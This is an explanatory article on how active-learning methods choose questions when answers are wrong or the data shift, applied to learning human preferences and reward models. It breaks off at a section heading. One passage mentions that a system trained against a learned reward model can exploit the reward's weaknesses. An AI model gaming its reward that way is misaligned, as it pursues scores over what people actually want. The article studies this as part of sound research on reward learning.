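# Active learning under wrong answers and distribution shift, and its use in eliciting preferences

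## How a learner chooses its questions, and how answers go wrong

Active learning is a form of machine learning in which the learning program (the learner) chooses which cases to have answered, rather than training on whatever answered examples it receives. Statisticians study a closely related approach called optimal experimental design. People use active learning because unanswered cases are often nearly free to collect, while answers are expensive. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, cites an estimate that marking the individual speech sounds in a recording can take 400 times as long as the recording lasts, or nearly seven hours of a trained linguist's time for one minute of audio.

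Each question is called a *query*, and the person, experiment or model that answers it is the *respondent* (papers also use oracle, labeler, annotator or teacher). Most commonly, the learner starts with a few answered cases and a large pool of unanswered ones. It fits a rule to the answers, then repeatedly picks a query from the pool, gets the answer and refits the rule until the budget runs out.

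### Sixteen prices

Suppose a shop wants to know the most that one customer would pay for a jar of honey, and the limit is one of 16 whole-dollar amounts, from $1 to $16. The learner can ask questions such as "Would you pay $9?" If her limit is $11, she says yes to $9, which leaves $9 to $16. She says no to $13, which leaves $9 to $12. She then says yes to $11 and no to $12, which leaves only $11. Each answer halves the list, so the learner can find any of the 16 limits with four correct answers.

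A learner that asks the same questions in random order needs more of them, a little over ten on average. To settle on $11, it needs both the yes at $11 and the no at $12, and those two can come anywhere among the 15 useful questions. The gap between random and well-chosen questions grows quickly with the size of the problem. For a task of this kind, Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* compares a million randomly chosen answers with about 20 well-chosen ones.

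The *hypothesis class* is the set of rules the learner searches, here the 16 possible limits. The *version space* is the part of that class that agrees with every answer so far. It starts with all 16 limits and shrinks to eight, four, two and then one.

Finding a single threshold on a line is close to the best case for active learning, and gains elsewhere are usually smaller. Settles illustrates a more ordinary case with 400 points in two overlapping groups. A simple classifier got 70% of the remaining points right after training on answers about 30 randomly chosen points, and 90% when the 30 points were chosen near its current dividing line. On the real task of telling posts about baseball from posts about hockey, 30 answers gave 73% accuracy with random choice and 81% with active learning. Choosing queries at random is called the *random baseline*, and an active method is worth using only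 if it beats this baseline.

Now let each of the customer's answers be wrong with probability 0.1. All four are right only 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time, so a method that looked perfect fails for one customer in three. The manner of failure is worse than the rate. Suppose the customer with the $11 limit slips on the first question and says no to $9. The learner strikes out everything from $9 up. It asks about $5, $7 and $8, gets three truthful answers, all yes, and reports a limit of $8. Any customer whose limit is $9 or more would end up at the same wrong figure after the same slip. Nothing in the later answers looks odd, and no later question can bring the truth back, because the learner never again asks about a price it has excluded. (A slip on the last question costs only a dollar.)

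Random questioning can expose wrong answers because it includes questions whose answers the learner could already have worked out. For example, a no at $9 followed by a yes at $10 cannot both be right. Binary search is faster because it skips these questions, but it loses this check on errors. A learner can regain some protection against errors by repeating questions, or by lowering the probability of a hypothesis after a contrary answer instead of deleting it as binary search does. With a 10% error rate, a no to $9 should leave a 10% chance that the limit is $9 or more.

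### Scoring the possible questions

Halving the list is an obvious plan when the hypotheses stand in a row. In general the learner needs a score for ranking the queries it could ask, and that score is the *acquisition function*. The simplest choice is uncertainty: ask about the case whose answer the current model predicts least firmly. A more principled score is *expected information gain*, the amount by which an answer should reduce the learner's uncertainty about the right hypothesis. Write θ for the unknown right hypothesis, x for a query and y for its answer. Then, given the answers so far,

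EIG(x) = H(θ) − E_y[ H(θ | x, y) ]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and E_y is the average over possible answers, weighted by how probable the learner's model makes each one. Sixteen equally probable limits carry 4 bits of uncertainty. If answers are always right, asking about $9 removes 1 bit, while asking about $2 removes only 0.34 bits on average because the answer will almost certainly be yes. If one answer in ten is wrong, asking about $9 removes only 0.53 bits.

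The same quantity has a second form, which Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, made the basis of a practical method:

EIG(x) = H(y | x) − E_θ[ H(y | x, θ) ]

This version is much easier to compute because it needs only the entropy of an answer, often a yes or no, rather than the entropy of a whole collection of hypotheses. A good query has a high first term, meaning the learner cannot predict the answer, and a low second term, meaning someone who knew the right hypothesis could. The lecture slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describe such a query as one where the "model is uncertain, but human can give a clear answer."

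Uncertainty sampling ignores the second term. If the learner asks the customer to call a coin toss, the answer is as uncertain as possible but gives no information about honey. Truong's *Model-Based Preference Optimization* gives a less contrived example, in which a learner has two equally probable hypotheses left and two queries to choose from. The chance of a yes to query A is 60% under one hypothesis and 80% under the other, while for query B it is 40% and 50%. Uncertainty sampling picks B because its answer is less predictable. But the two probabilities are further apart for A, and the expected information gain is about 0.035 bits for A against 0.007 for B.

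Finding the best sequence of questions is generally intractable, so in practice learners repeatedly pick the best next question. Houlsby and colleagues cite results showing that this greedy policy can come close to the optimum.

Every probability in both formulas comes from the learner's own model of how people answer. A learner that assumes perfect answers scores the question about $9 at 1 bit, but if one answer in ten is wrong, the question provides only 0.53 bits. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, call expected information gain particularly fragile for this reason. The learner uses the assumed model both to predict which answers will come and to decide what to conclude from them, so if the model is wrong, the score can favor queries that look highly informative but are not.

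### From price limits to preferences

For preferences more complex than a price limit, researchers usually assume that a person has a *utility function*, a rule that gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person likes more. The hypothesis class is then a set of utility functions. For example, it might contain every way of weighing a honey's price against its sweetness and origin, and each choice the customer makes is evidence against some of these weightings.

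People find it hard to state utilities as numbers, so queries are often choices between two options. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, report that in some domains people found comparisons easier to give than scores, and that the comparisons were equally useful for learning. To learn from choices, one needs an assumption about how they depend on utility. The standard one is the *Bradley–Terry model*:

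P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

When two options have equal utility, the person has a 50% chance of choosing either. A difference of 1 gives the better option a 73% chance, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every utility leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences. Multiplying every utility by ten makes the person's choices nearly deterministic, so the scale of the utilities also measures how reliably the person chooses.

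A *reward model* is a model trained on such choices to score outputs or behavior by how much people would prefer them. For text, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual recipe. Engineers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state into a single number r. They show it pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that a person chose and one that the person rejected, and adjust it to minimize

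−log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula. In effect this is logistic regression on differences in score. A second model can then train against the scores, so that people need not judge everything it produces. Because the raw scores have no fixed zero, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts choices it has not seen, and by the behavior it leads to.

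Christiano and colleagues used human preferences to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. People watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and said which they preferred, and about an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. In an early trial of active learning for preferences, the team trained several reward models and sent people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. Choosing pairs this way made performance worse in some tasks. They call the method a crude approximation and leave the use of expected information gain, or a similar measure, to later work.

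### Ways for an answer to be wrong

*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) lists three assumptions of textbook active learning: every case has one true answer, the respondent gives it without error, and all cases are equally hard to answer. Real answers violate these assumptions in several ways, and a remedy for one problem can be useless against another.

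The mildest kind of wrong answer is an *independent error*. A customer means yes but presses no, and would probably get it right if the shop asked again. Asking the question several times and taking the majority answer reduces such errors. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for training learners with simulated teachers, includes a teacher whose choice flips with a fixed probability, however easy the question is.

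Other errors are *more frequent on close calls*. A customer with an $11 limit will hardly ever misjudge an offer at $2, but may well waver over $11 or $12. In the Bradley–Terry model, the error rate likewise falls as the difference in utility grows. This pattern matters more in active learning because an efficient search concentrates on close calls. In the honey example, the last two questions were about $11 and $12. The learner therefore meets a higher error rate than it would with random questions, although each of these errors does little harm. Learners that compose their own queries can even generate questions that people cannot answer. Settles recounts a 1992 experiment in which Baum and Lang had people label handwritten characters generated by the learner, and many of the images were hybrids that no one could recognize as any symbol.

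Real people probably make careless mistakes as well as errors on pairs that are hard to tell apart. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which means a 5% error rate even when one option is clearly better. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that they did not explain where the 10% came from, and estimates the figure from data instead. A figure of 10% may be too low for some tasks, since *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) cites human error rates of 12% to 37% from an earlier study.

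A *persistent error* recurs when the same question is repeated. Suppose the customer thinks the price is for two jars. She will say yes to $14 every time she is asked, and a learner that counts her repeated answers as independent evidence will grow more certain of something false. Asking a different question, or asking a different person, helps.

*Systematic errors* follow a pattern across queries. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeler who rewards a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. Length can bias judgments too. One widely used set of instructions for language models serving as judges, reprinted in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warns against favoring longer responses or whichever response comes first. *B-Pref* simulates another systematic error, short-sightedness, with a teacher who gives more weight to the end of a clip than to its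 beginning. These errors are hard to detect from the answers alone, because a consistent bias toward long text looks just like a real preference for it. More data does not help, because the reward model just learns the bias more precisely.

Finally, *preferences can change during questioning*. A customer who has said no to honey at $12 may start to think of $12 as a bargain after turning it down at $13. Her first answer was correct when she gave it but is wrong now. If she is asked about $12 again and says yes, her two truthful answers can leave the version space empty. Questions can also change her preferences by teaching her about the options or by tiring her.

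If one person labels a joke offensive and another labels it harmless, both may be reporting their views accurately. Gruber and colleagues distinguish this kind of disagreement from mistakes and criticize much of the work on active learning for treating all disagreement as noise. A method that averages these differences away learns preferences that don't belong to any particular person.

### When no hypothesis fits, and when the cases change

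A learner can also fail when every answer is correct. *Misspecification* means that no hypothesis in the class matches the truth. Suppose the customer distrusts cheap honey and refuses anything under $6, as well as anything over $11. No single upper limit describes her choices. Binary search asks about $9, $13, $11 and $12, gets truthful answers and reports a limit of $11. It wrongly predicts that she would pay $3, and none of its questions could have revealed the error. The rule is wrong at five of the 16 prices, and no other upper limit does better, so the *best-in-class error* is 5/16. *Agnostic learning* aims for this error without assuming that any hypothesis in the class is right.

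Preference models can also be misspecified. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two ways in which people's choices violate the Bradley–Terry assumptions. One is a cycle, in which a person chooses jar A over B for its price, B over C for its taste, and C over A because it is local. No utility function can represent all three preferences. If she answers about each pair equally often and always the same way, the best-fitting utilities are all equal, so the model predicts a 50% chance of either choice in each pair, even though her choices never vary. The other violation is a mixed population. If half the customers always choose A and the other half always choose B, one utility function fitted to everyone's choices gives the two jars equal utility, as it would for a single customer who could not decide. The learner's model of the errors can be misspecified too, for instance when it treats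 persistent errors as independent.

*Covariate shift* is a difference between the inputs a learner trained on and those it meets in use, while the right answer to each input stays the same. For example, a learner might predict that the customer who refuses cheap honey will pay anything up to $11. If the shop only ever charges $8 to $16, this rule makes no mistakes. If the shop holds a sale and charges $1 to $10, the rule is wrong at half the prices, even though the customer's preferences haven't changed. A rule that is correct at every price would still be correct during the sale, so shift does the most damage when combined with misspecification. But even when the class contains the correct rule, the learner may have too few answers from the region that later matters.

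That sale caused a distribution shift from outside the learner. New users, products and topics do the same, and so does training a system against a reward model, because the system begins to produce outputs unlike those that people compared. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by collecting comparisons throughout training, which kept the system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

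The learner causes another shift by selecting its queries. Even if the pool of cases represents later use well, the cases the learner picks from it will not. Dasgupta calls this sampling bias and gives an example in which 90% of the cases lie in two large groups and the rest in two small ones. The first random sample misses one of the small groups. Every later query goes to the other small group, where the current boundary lies, so even with infinitely many answers the learner settles on a rule with 5% error when 2.5% was available. The learner does have a record of how it selected its queries, which makes this shift easier to correct than a change in the world that nobody has seen yet.

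Six kinds of evidence bear on how well active learning works under wrong answers and distribution shift. Proofs give guarantees, but only for problems that meet their assumptions. In experiments on standard datasets, researchers introduce the wrong labels and shifts themselves, so they can measure how much a method's performance drops and whether it still beats the random baseline. Simulated respondents give researchers the same control over preferences and let them break one assumption at a time, but make only the errors that someone thought to program. Studies of real people show which errors occur and how often, although researchers can't check the answers against a person's true utilities. Training runs on language models test whether better-chosen comparisons lead to a better final model, but they involve so many steps that it can be hard to tell which ones made the difference. For predictors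 far more powerful than any that exist, with more hypotheses than anyone could list, the only evidence is argument, some of it mathematical. Argument can establish what would follow from stated assumptions and identify ways a scheme could fail, but it can't show how often those failures would happen.

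## Proofs about searching among known hypotheses when answers are wrong

The strongest guarantees cover the easiest case, in which the right hypothesis is on a finite list, such as the honey shop's 16 price limits. Lists that omit the right hypothesis need separate proofs. When one answer in ten is wrong, binary search over the 16 limits fails for one customer in three. The obvious remedy is to ask every question more than once.

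### Asking again

Suppose the shop asks each of its four questions three times and takes the majority answer. The majority is wrong if two or three of the answers are wrong, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. All four majorities are right 0.972⁴ = 89% of the time, up from 66% when each question is asked once. This takes 12 answers instead of four, or just under nine on average if the shop asks a third time only when the first two answers disagree.

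A longer search needs more repetitions per question, because a wrong majority on any question makes the search fail. Binary search over 1,000 ordered hypotheses takes ten questions. To succeed 99% of the time at a 10% error rate, the learner must ask each question nine times, for a total of 90 answers. Stopping each question once one side has five votes lowers the average total to about 55. In *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, Nowak (2009) shows that repeating each question a number of times that grows with the logarithm of the number of questions is enough, and conjectures that no scheme built on repetition can avoid this logarithmic factor.

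Repeating questions works with any plan of questions, whether or not the hypotheses are ordered. *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation* (2019) describes a result by Kääriäinen that repetition can turn a plan needing C questions when every answer is right into one for noisy answers needing on the order of C log C log log C questions. The error rate may differ between questions and between hypotheses, as long as it stays below one half by a fixed margin. But the errors must be independent each time a question is repeated. A customer who thinks the price is for two jars will make the same mistake every time, so repeating the question doesn't help.

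### Keeping every hypothesis

Majority voting wastes information. A vote of two to one counts the same as a vote of three to nothing, and after either one the learner deletes half the list for good. It does better to delete nothing:

1. Give every hypothesis a weight, equal to its probability before any questions.
2. Ask the question that splits the total weight most evenly. For hypotheses in a row, this is the question nearest the weighted median.
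3. Multiply each weight by the probability of the answer under that hypothesis. With a 10% error rate, that means 0.9 for hypotheses that agree with the answer and 0.1 for the rest.
4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and return to step 2.

Take again the customer with the $11 limit who slips on the first question and says no to $9.

| Question | Answer | Weight on a limit of $8 | Weight on limits of $9 or more |
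|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | no (a slip) | 11% | 10% |
| $5 | yes | 19% | 17% |
| $7 | yes | 32% | 28% |
| $8 | yes | 49% | 44% |
| $9 | yes | 11% | 88% |

The first four questions are the same as in binary search after this slip, but binary search then stopped and returned $8. Here the weights are still nearly even between $8 and everything above it, so the most even split is at $9 again. The learner therefore repeats the question that was answered wrongly. It has no rule for double-checking and repeats a question only when the answers so far make it worth asking again.

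Horstein (1963) and Burnashev and Zigangirov (1974) worked on early versions of this search. They assumed that errors are independent and that every question has the same error rate, which the learner knows.

### The fewest answers that could be enough

The second form of expected information gain puts a ceiling on what any such method can achieve. Its first term, the entropy of the answer, is at most 1 bit for a yes or no. If every answer is wrong with probability p, the term subtracted from it is

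H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An answer therefore carries at most 1 − H(p) bits, whatever the question. Identifying one of n equally probable hypotheses takes log₂ n bits, so a learner needs at least log₂ n / (1 − H(p)) answers on average to be nearly certain.

| Error rate | Most an answer can carry | Answers for 1,000 hypotheses | Answers for 1,000,000 hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 10 | 20 |
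| 10% | 0.531 bits | 19 | 38 |
| 20% | 0.278 bits | 36 | 72 |
| 30% | 0.119 bits | 84 | 168 |
| 40% | 0.029 bits | 343 | 686 |

Making the list of hypotheses a thousand times longer only doubles the number of questions needed, while raising the error rate from 10% to 40% multiplies it by 18, so someone designing a questionnaire has more to gain from clearer questions than from a shorter list.

Reweighting comes close to this limit. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, give Burnashev and Zigangirov's bound on the average number of answers needed for a failure rate of δ:

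( log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − p)/p) ) / (1 − H(p))

For 1,000 hypotheses, a 10% error rate and 99% success, this comes to about 37 answers. Repetition took 90, or 55 with early stopping.

The proofs took decades to settle. Ben-Or and Hassidim rediscovered essentially the same method in 2008, but in *Noisy searching*, Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021) found flaws in their argument. The more serious flaw is specific to learners that choose their questions. Ben-Or and Hassidim selected the questions on one side of the target and treated the answers to them as independent coin tosses. The errors are independent, but where the learner asks next depends on earlier answers, so a set of questions selected by position is not a fair sample. Dereniowski and colleagues give a correct proof and also show that when some hypotheses are more probable than others at the start, the entropy of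 those starting probabilities replaces log₂ n as the main term. Good prior knowledge therefore reduces the number of questions needed even when answers are noisy.

Bounds of this kind can mislead when they leave out constant factors. As the list gets longer, the number of answers needed grows more slowly for Karp and Kleinberg's two 2007 algorithms than for plain repetition. But Gretta and Price estimate that the better of the two needs fewer answers than repetition only when the list has more than about 10 to the power of 10¹¹ entries. In tests where the answers were close to coin tosses, Gretta and Price's own method needed fewer answers than repetition from about 1,000 entries upward. At a billion entries, repetition needed 2.3 times as many answers as their method.

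### When errors cluster near the answer

A fixed error rate is a poor description of the honey customer, who never misjudges an offer of $2 but wavers over $11 and $12. Gretta and Price instead require only that the chance of a no never falls as the price rises, and the learner need not know that chance at any price. Their theorem guarantees that the search finds a place where the chance of a no crosses a target such as 50%, to within a tolerance ε. This is weaker than finding an exact limit, but a customer who truly wavers between two prices may not have a more exact limit to find.

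When the target is 50%, the number of answers needed grows roughly as 1/ε², where ε is the tolerance, so halving the tolerance roughly quadruples the number of answers. Comparisons between options raise the same difficulty. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two jars whose utilities differ by 0.2 produce a 45% error rate, and it takes more than 70 answers about such a pair to match the information in one answer with a 10% error rate. So when error rates differ between questions, a question that splits the weights evenly is not necessarily a good one.

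### Lists without an order

Utility functions are not ordered along a line, so there may be no median to ask about. Nowak's *noisy generalized binary search* still weights the hypotheses, and it chooses the query for which the total weights behind yes and no are most nearly equal. After each answer, it multiplies the weight of every hypothesis that disagrees by β and the weight of every hypothesis that agrees by 1 − β. The designer sets β between the highest error rate α and one half. Nowak proves that after m answers, a slightly randomized version picks the wrong one of N hypotheses with probability at most N e^(−λm).

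The size of λ depends on α, β and how evenly the available queries can split the hypotheses. Nowak shows that the conditions hold for rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a cutoff, if the learner can ask about any combination of features. If a utility function adds up points for price, sweetness and origin, each choice between two jars follows a rule of this kind. With α = 0.1 and the best choice of β, λ is 0.1, and the theorem guarantees a 99% chance of identifying the right hypothesis among 1,000 after 115 answers. That is six times the information limit, and part of the gap may come from the proof rather than the method.

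Nowak's assumptions suit human answerers fairly well, because error rates may vary from question to question and the designer needs only an upper bound, β, on them. But the guarantee holds only if every error rate is below β, β is below one half, errors are independent each time a question is asked, and the truth is on the list. A shop with only 20 jars in stock may lack the queries that the theorem needs. And because the learner reweights every hypothesis after every answer, the list has to be short enough to write down.

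Some queries allow more than a yes or no. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) extends the weighted median to networks of options. The learner shows the respondent one option, and the respondent either accepts it or points to a neighboring option closer to the target. For example, a customer might ask for the same honey but a little sweeter.

Choosing questions well is hard for an arbitrary list of hypotheses and questions, even when every answer is correct. Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, recount Dasgupta's result that, with N hypotheses, always splitting the remaining ones as evenly as possible needs at most on the order of log N times as many questions as the best plan. They prove that finding a plan within some constant times log N of the best is NP-hard, so no fast method can do it in general unless P = NP.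 Zhuo and Nagarajan (2025), in *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree*, give an algorithm that stays within a factor of 8 ln N of the best plan for any question costs and starting probabilities. For 1,000 hypotheses, that factor is about 55. Theorists call such results "near-optimal" because the factor grows slowly with the length of the list, but the guarantee can be weak for a list of any particular size.

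### Errors that repeat

When errors are persistent, repeating a question does not help, but reweighting can still work. If each question has its own independent chance of a persistent error, a learner that asks each question only once receives the same kind of answers as it would under independent errors. The learner can fail when it runs out of new questions. For example, the limits $11 and $12 differ only in the answer about $12, so if the customer always gets that answer wrong, asking about other prices on the list cannot correct the error.

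In *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) convert a problem with persistent errors into one without errors. Suppose a respondent answers exactly one of three questions wrong, and the learner doesn't know which. One hypothesis predicts yes to all three, and the other predicts no to all three. The learner replaces each hypothesis with three copies, one for each question that could have the wrong answer. The first hypothesis becomes no-yes-yes, yes-no-yes and yes-yes-no, and the second becomes the three patterns with a single yes. Each copy predicts every answer with certainty, and no pattern belongs to both hypotheses. The learner only needs to find out which group of copies, or *equivalence class*, contains the true one. In general, correcting one persistent error this way requires any two hypotheses to differ on at least three questions.

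One natural way of choosing questions, splitting the copies as evenly as possible, can then go badly wrong. It can waste questions on finding out which error the respondent made, when the learner only needs to know which hypothesis is right. Golovin and colleagues construct a case with n copies in which one question would identify the right hypothesis, but splitting evenly takes n/2 questions on average.

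The other is to maximize expected information gain about the right hypothesis, which can take far more questions than necessary. For example, a learner may have to choose among 1,024 hypotheses, numbered in binary with ten digits. Ten questions on a form each ask for one digit, but half of all respondents misread the form and reverse all ten answers. One check question reveals whether a respondent has misread it. There are also 1,024 plain questions, such as "Is it number 1?", which nobody misreads. The check question and the ten digits together identify the hypothesis in 11 answers. But the check question alone has zero expected information gain about the right hypothesis, and so does a digit that may or may not be reversed. A plain question has a small positive gain, so the learner asks those one after another, more than 500 of them on average. Golovin and colleagues prove that the ratio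 of questions asked to questions needed grows in proportion to n/log n, where n is the number of hypotheses. They also prove that the same failure affects every method that scores a question only by how it changes the probabilities of the hypotheses.

The paper's own criterion, EC², draws a line between every two copies that belong to different hypotheses and weights it by the product of their probabilities. An answer cuts a line when it rules out the copy at either end. The learner asks the question that is expected to cut the most weight for its cost, and stops when no lines are left. In the example with the misread form, the check question cuts three-quarters of the total weight, as does any one of the digits, while a plain question cuts about 0.3% on average. EC² therefore starts with the right kind of question. The reason is a property called *adaptive submodularity*, which means that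 the expected weight a question cuts never rises as answers come in. Information gain about the hypothesis lacks this property, since a digit gives no information before the check question and a full bit after it.

Golovin and colleagues stated that EC² costs at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times as much as the best possible plan, where p is the probability of the least likely copy. That guarantee relied on a general theorem by Golovin and Krause, and in 2017 Nan and Saligrama pointed out a flaw in the theorem's proof. Golovin and Krause replaced the theorem with a weaker version, in which the factor is squared. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) then showed that both versions are false. It gives an example with four items where both formulas imply that the greedy method is optimal, but the method costs 15% more than the best plan.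 *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan, 2022) had already proved a bound four times as large as the original, which for EC² is 4(2 ln(1/p) + 1).

The bound is enough to separate EC² from information gain on very long lists of hypotheses, but it can be uninformative on short ones. With 1,000 equally probable hypotheses and 20 questions, one of which gets a wrong answer, the bound allows 83 times as many questions as the best plan uses. Asking all 20 takes well under twice as many as the best plan.

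EC² reaches the conclusion that the learner would have reached by asking every available question, and that conclusion can be false. If the respondent always favors longer texts and no copy on the list includes that habit, asking every question leads to the wrong conclusion, and EC² reaches it with fewer questions. The designer has to list the possible patterns of error in advance, with a probability for each, and such lists grow fast. Allowing up to three wrong answers among 100 questions gives each hypothesis 166,751 copies.

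For this reason, Golovin and colleagues built a faster approximation. They tested it on choices between lotteries, to find out which of four economic theories best described a person. In simulations with noisy choices, both uncertainty sampling and even splitting did worse than random questions. The new method did best, followed by information gain, but information gain was marginally ahead when the theories' parameters were also uncertain. The team also asked 11 people 30 questions each and classified seven of the people as maximizers of expected value.

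How much of this carries over depends on how errors are linked. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (Chen, Hassani and Krause, 2016) cites a proof that maximizing information gain is near-optimal when the answers are independent of one another once the right hypothesis is fixed. Separate slips meet this condition, but a misunderstanding that affects many answers at once does not. The paper also extends EC² to persistent errors that the learner can never fully resolve. Shrinking the weight of each line in proportion to how improbable the answer was doesn't work, because a coin toss then shrinks every line. In the paper's example, the toss scores 0.18 and a reliable question scores 0.112, so the learner chooses the toss. The corrected score gives a pure coin toss zero. The paper's theorem requires yes-or-no answers, known error rates and independent flips.

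Jia, Navidi and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree and Adaptive Submodular Ranking with Noisy Outcomes*, describe a respondent who answers some questions reliably and the others by a coin toss, with the same result if the question is repeated. The learner knows which questions are reliable under each hypothesis. The paper's methods handle any number of coin-toss questions, and in numerical tests the adaptive ones typically came within 20% of an information-theoretic minimum number of questions. But the theorems guarantee finding the right hypothesis every time, which requires any two hypotheses to disagree on at least one question that is reliable under both. If honey customers toss a coin at their limit and at the price just above it, this condition holds only if the possible limits are at least $3 apart.

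### Respondents who lie a limited number of times

In the Rényi–Ulam game, the respondent chooses when to lie but may do so at most k times. The learner needs to know k but not the probability of a wrong answer.

A counting argument gives the minimum number of questions needed when some answers may be lies. If there are n hypotheses and at most one of q answers is a lie, each hypothesis can produce q + 1 different sequences of answers, one without a lie and one for each place where the lie could fall. No two hypotheses can share a sequence, because the learner couldn't then tell them apart. Only 2^q sequences exist, so n(q + 1) ≤ 2^q. For 16 hypotheses, the learner needs at least seven questions, and seven are enough if it can ask about any set of prices, for instance whether the limit is an even number. For 1,000 hypotheses, the minimum rises from 10 questions without lies to 14 with one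 lie, 18 with two and 21 with three.

On long lists of equally probable hypotheses, each further lie adds about log₂ log₂ n questions, a result Dereniowski and colleagues credit to Rivest and others. *Sequence prediction under a lying oracle* (2026), which connects the game to sequential prediction, covers unequal probabilities, where finding a hypothesis of prior probability μ takes about log(1/μ) questions plus an overhead of order k log log(1/μ). Two other recent papers, *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold* (2025) and *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions* (2026), assume independent random errors and extend the theory from search to other computations.

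A fixed limit on the number of wrong answers suits a short questionnaire better than a long one, because people make more mistakes the more questions they answer. Some theorists instead limit the share of wrong answers, and require the limit to hold after every answer. With a limit of 10%, the first nine answers must all be right, which few people could guarantee.

Price and Zhou point out that always asking the single most informative question works when errors are random, but an adversary who can predict the question can corrupt its answer. Their algorithm therefore picks each question at random from a set of informative ones.

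### Respondents who hold answers back

A respondent who is paid per answer has a reason to slow down learning, and can do so without lying. *The Human-AI Substitution Game* (Yan and Zhang, 2024) studies a respondent who knows the correct hypothesis and may either answer truthfully or decline. Under the contract, the learner pays for each answer but not for refusals, and pays nothing unless the answers are enough to identify the correct hypothesis.

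Refusals can raise the cost exponentially. Suppose again that there are 1,024 numbered hypotheses and that nobody misreads anything. The available questions are ten about the number's binary digits and 1,024 of the form "Is it number k?" A respondent who answers the digit questions is paid for ten answers, but one who declines them leaves only the "Is it number k?" questions and can collect up to 1,023 payments.

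Under the contract, a refusal can give the learner information. If the honey customer declines to answer about $9, no other answer can distinguish a limit of $8 from a limit of $9. Since she has promised to leave her limit identifiable, it cannot be either of them, and the learner rules out both without paying for an answer. Yan and Zhang call the hypotheses that remain the *effective version space*. They prove that splitting it as evenly as possible costs at most about ln N times the best guarantee that any learner could have. If the respondent breaks the promise, the learner detects this when no identifiable hypothesis is left, and stops. In one of their constructions, it has by then paid for a number of answers that grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, while ordinary splitting pays for a number proportional to the number of questions.

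This reasoning depends on why the customer didn't answer. If she skipped the $9 question because she couldn't decide, her limit is probably close to $9, and the learner has ruled out the two most likely values.

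## Proofs for the case where no hypothesis fits

Suppose a customer will pay any price up to $15, except that she always refuses the $9 jar because she dislikes the brand. None of the honey shop's 16 price limits describes her. A limit of $15 comes closest, since it is wrong only at $9. Binary search asks about $9 first, gets a no and ends at a limit of $8, which is wrong at six of the 16 prices. Asking about $9 again doesn't help, because she refuses that jar every time. Reweighting also fails, because a learner that expects independent errors returns to $9 and grows more confident in a limit of $8 with each refusal.

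*Agnostic active learning* sets a goal that a learner can reach even when no hypothesis fits. With high probability, the learner must return a rule whose error is at most ν + ε, where ν is the best-in-class error (1/16 for this customer) and ε is the excess error the designer will tolerate. Error is the share of cases, drawn from a fixed distribution, on which the rule's output differs from the respondent's answer, for whatever reason.

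### Discarding hypotheses more cautiously

Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, made the first real progress on this problem with an algorithm called A² (for "agnostic active"). It works as follows:

1. Find the cases on which at least two surviving hypotheses disagree. These form the *region of disagreement*.
2. Draw cases at random from that region and get them answered.
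3. For each surviving hypothesis, compute an upper and a lower confidence bound on its error within the region.
4. Discard a hypothesis if its lower bound is higher than another hypothesis's upper bound.
5. Once the region has shrunk by half, start again with fresh cases from the smaller region. Stop when the remaining uncertainty could change the overall error by no more than ε.

At the start, the honey limits disagree about every price from $2 to $16. Suppose the learner asks about 200 random prices in that range and uses standard (Hoeffding) bounds, which extend 13 percentage points on either side of each estimate. If the answers come out in their expected proportions, the $15 limit has an error of 7% in this range, with an upper bound of 19%. The $8 limit has an error of 40%, and its lower bound of 27% is above that 19%, so the learner discards it, along with every other limit up to $11.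 The remaining limits, $12 to $16, disagree only about prices from $13 to $16. They all predict a yes at $9, so the learner stops asking about the jar that misled binary search. It needs about 210 more answers to single out $15.

With the same kind of bounds and prices drawn at random from all 16, the learner would need about 3,300 answers. (With so few prices, and a customer who never changes her answers, the shop could simply ask about each price once. A² is meant for pools too large for that.)

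The surviving hypotheses all make the same predictions outside the region, so they have the same error there and can be compared fairly on the cases inside it. The learner samples those cases at random rather than picking a single informative case. A hypothesis can do badly on the queries and still be the best available. For example, a rule that is wrong on 5% of all cases will contradict half the answers if all its errors lie in a region that covers 10% of cases. A² keeps this rule unless another one does clearly better on the same region.

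### How fast the region shrinks

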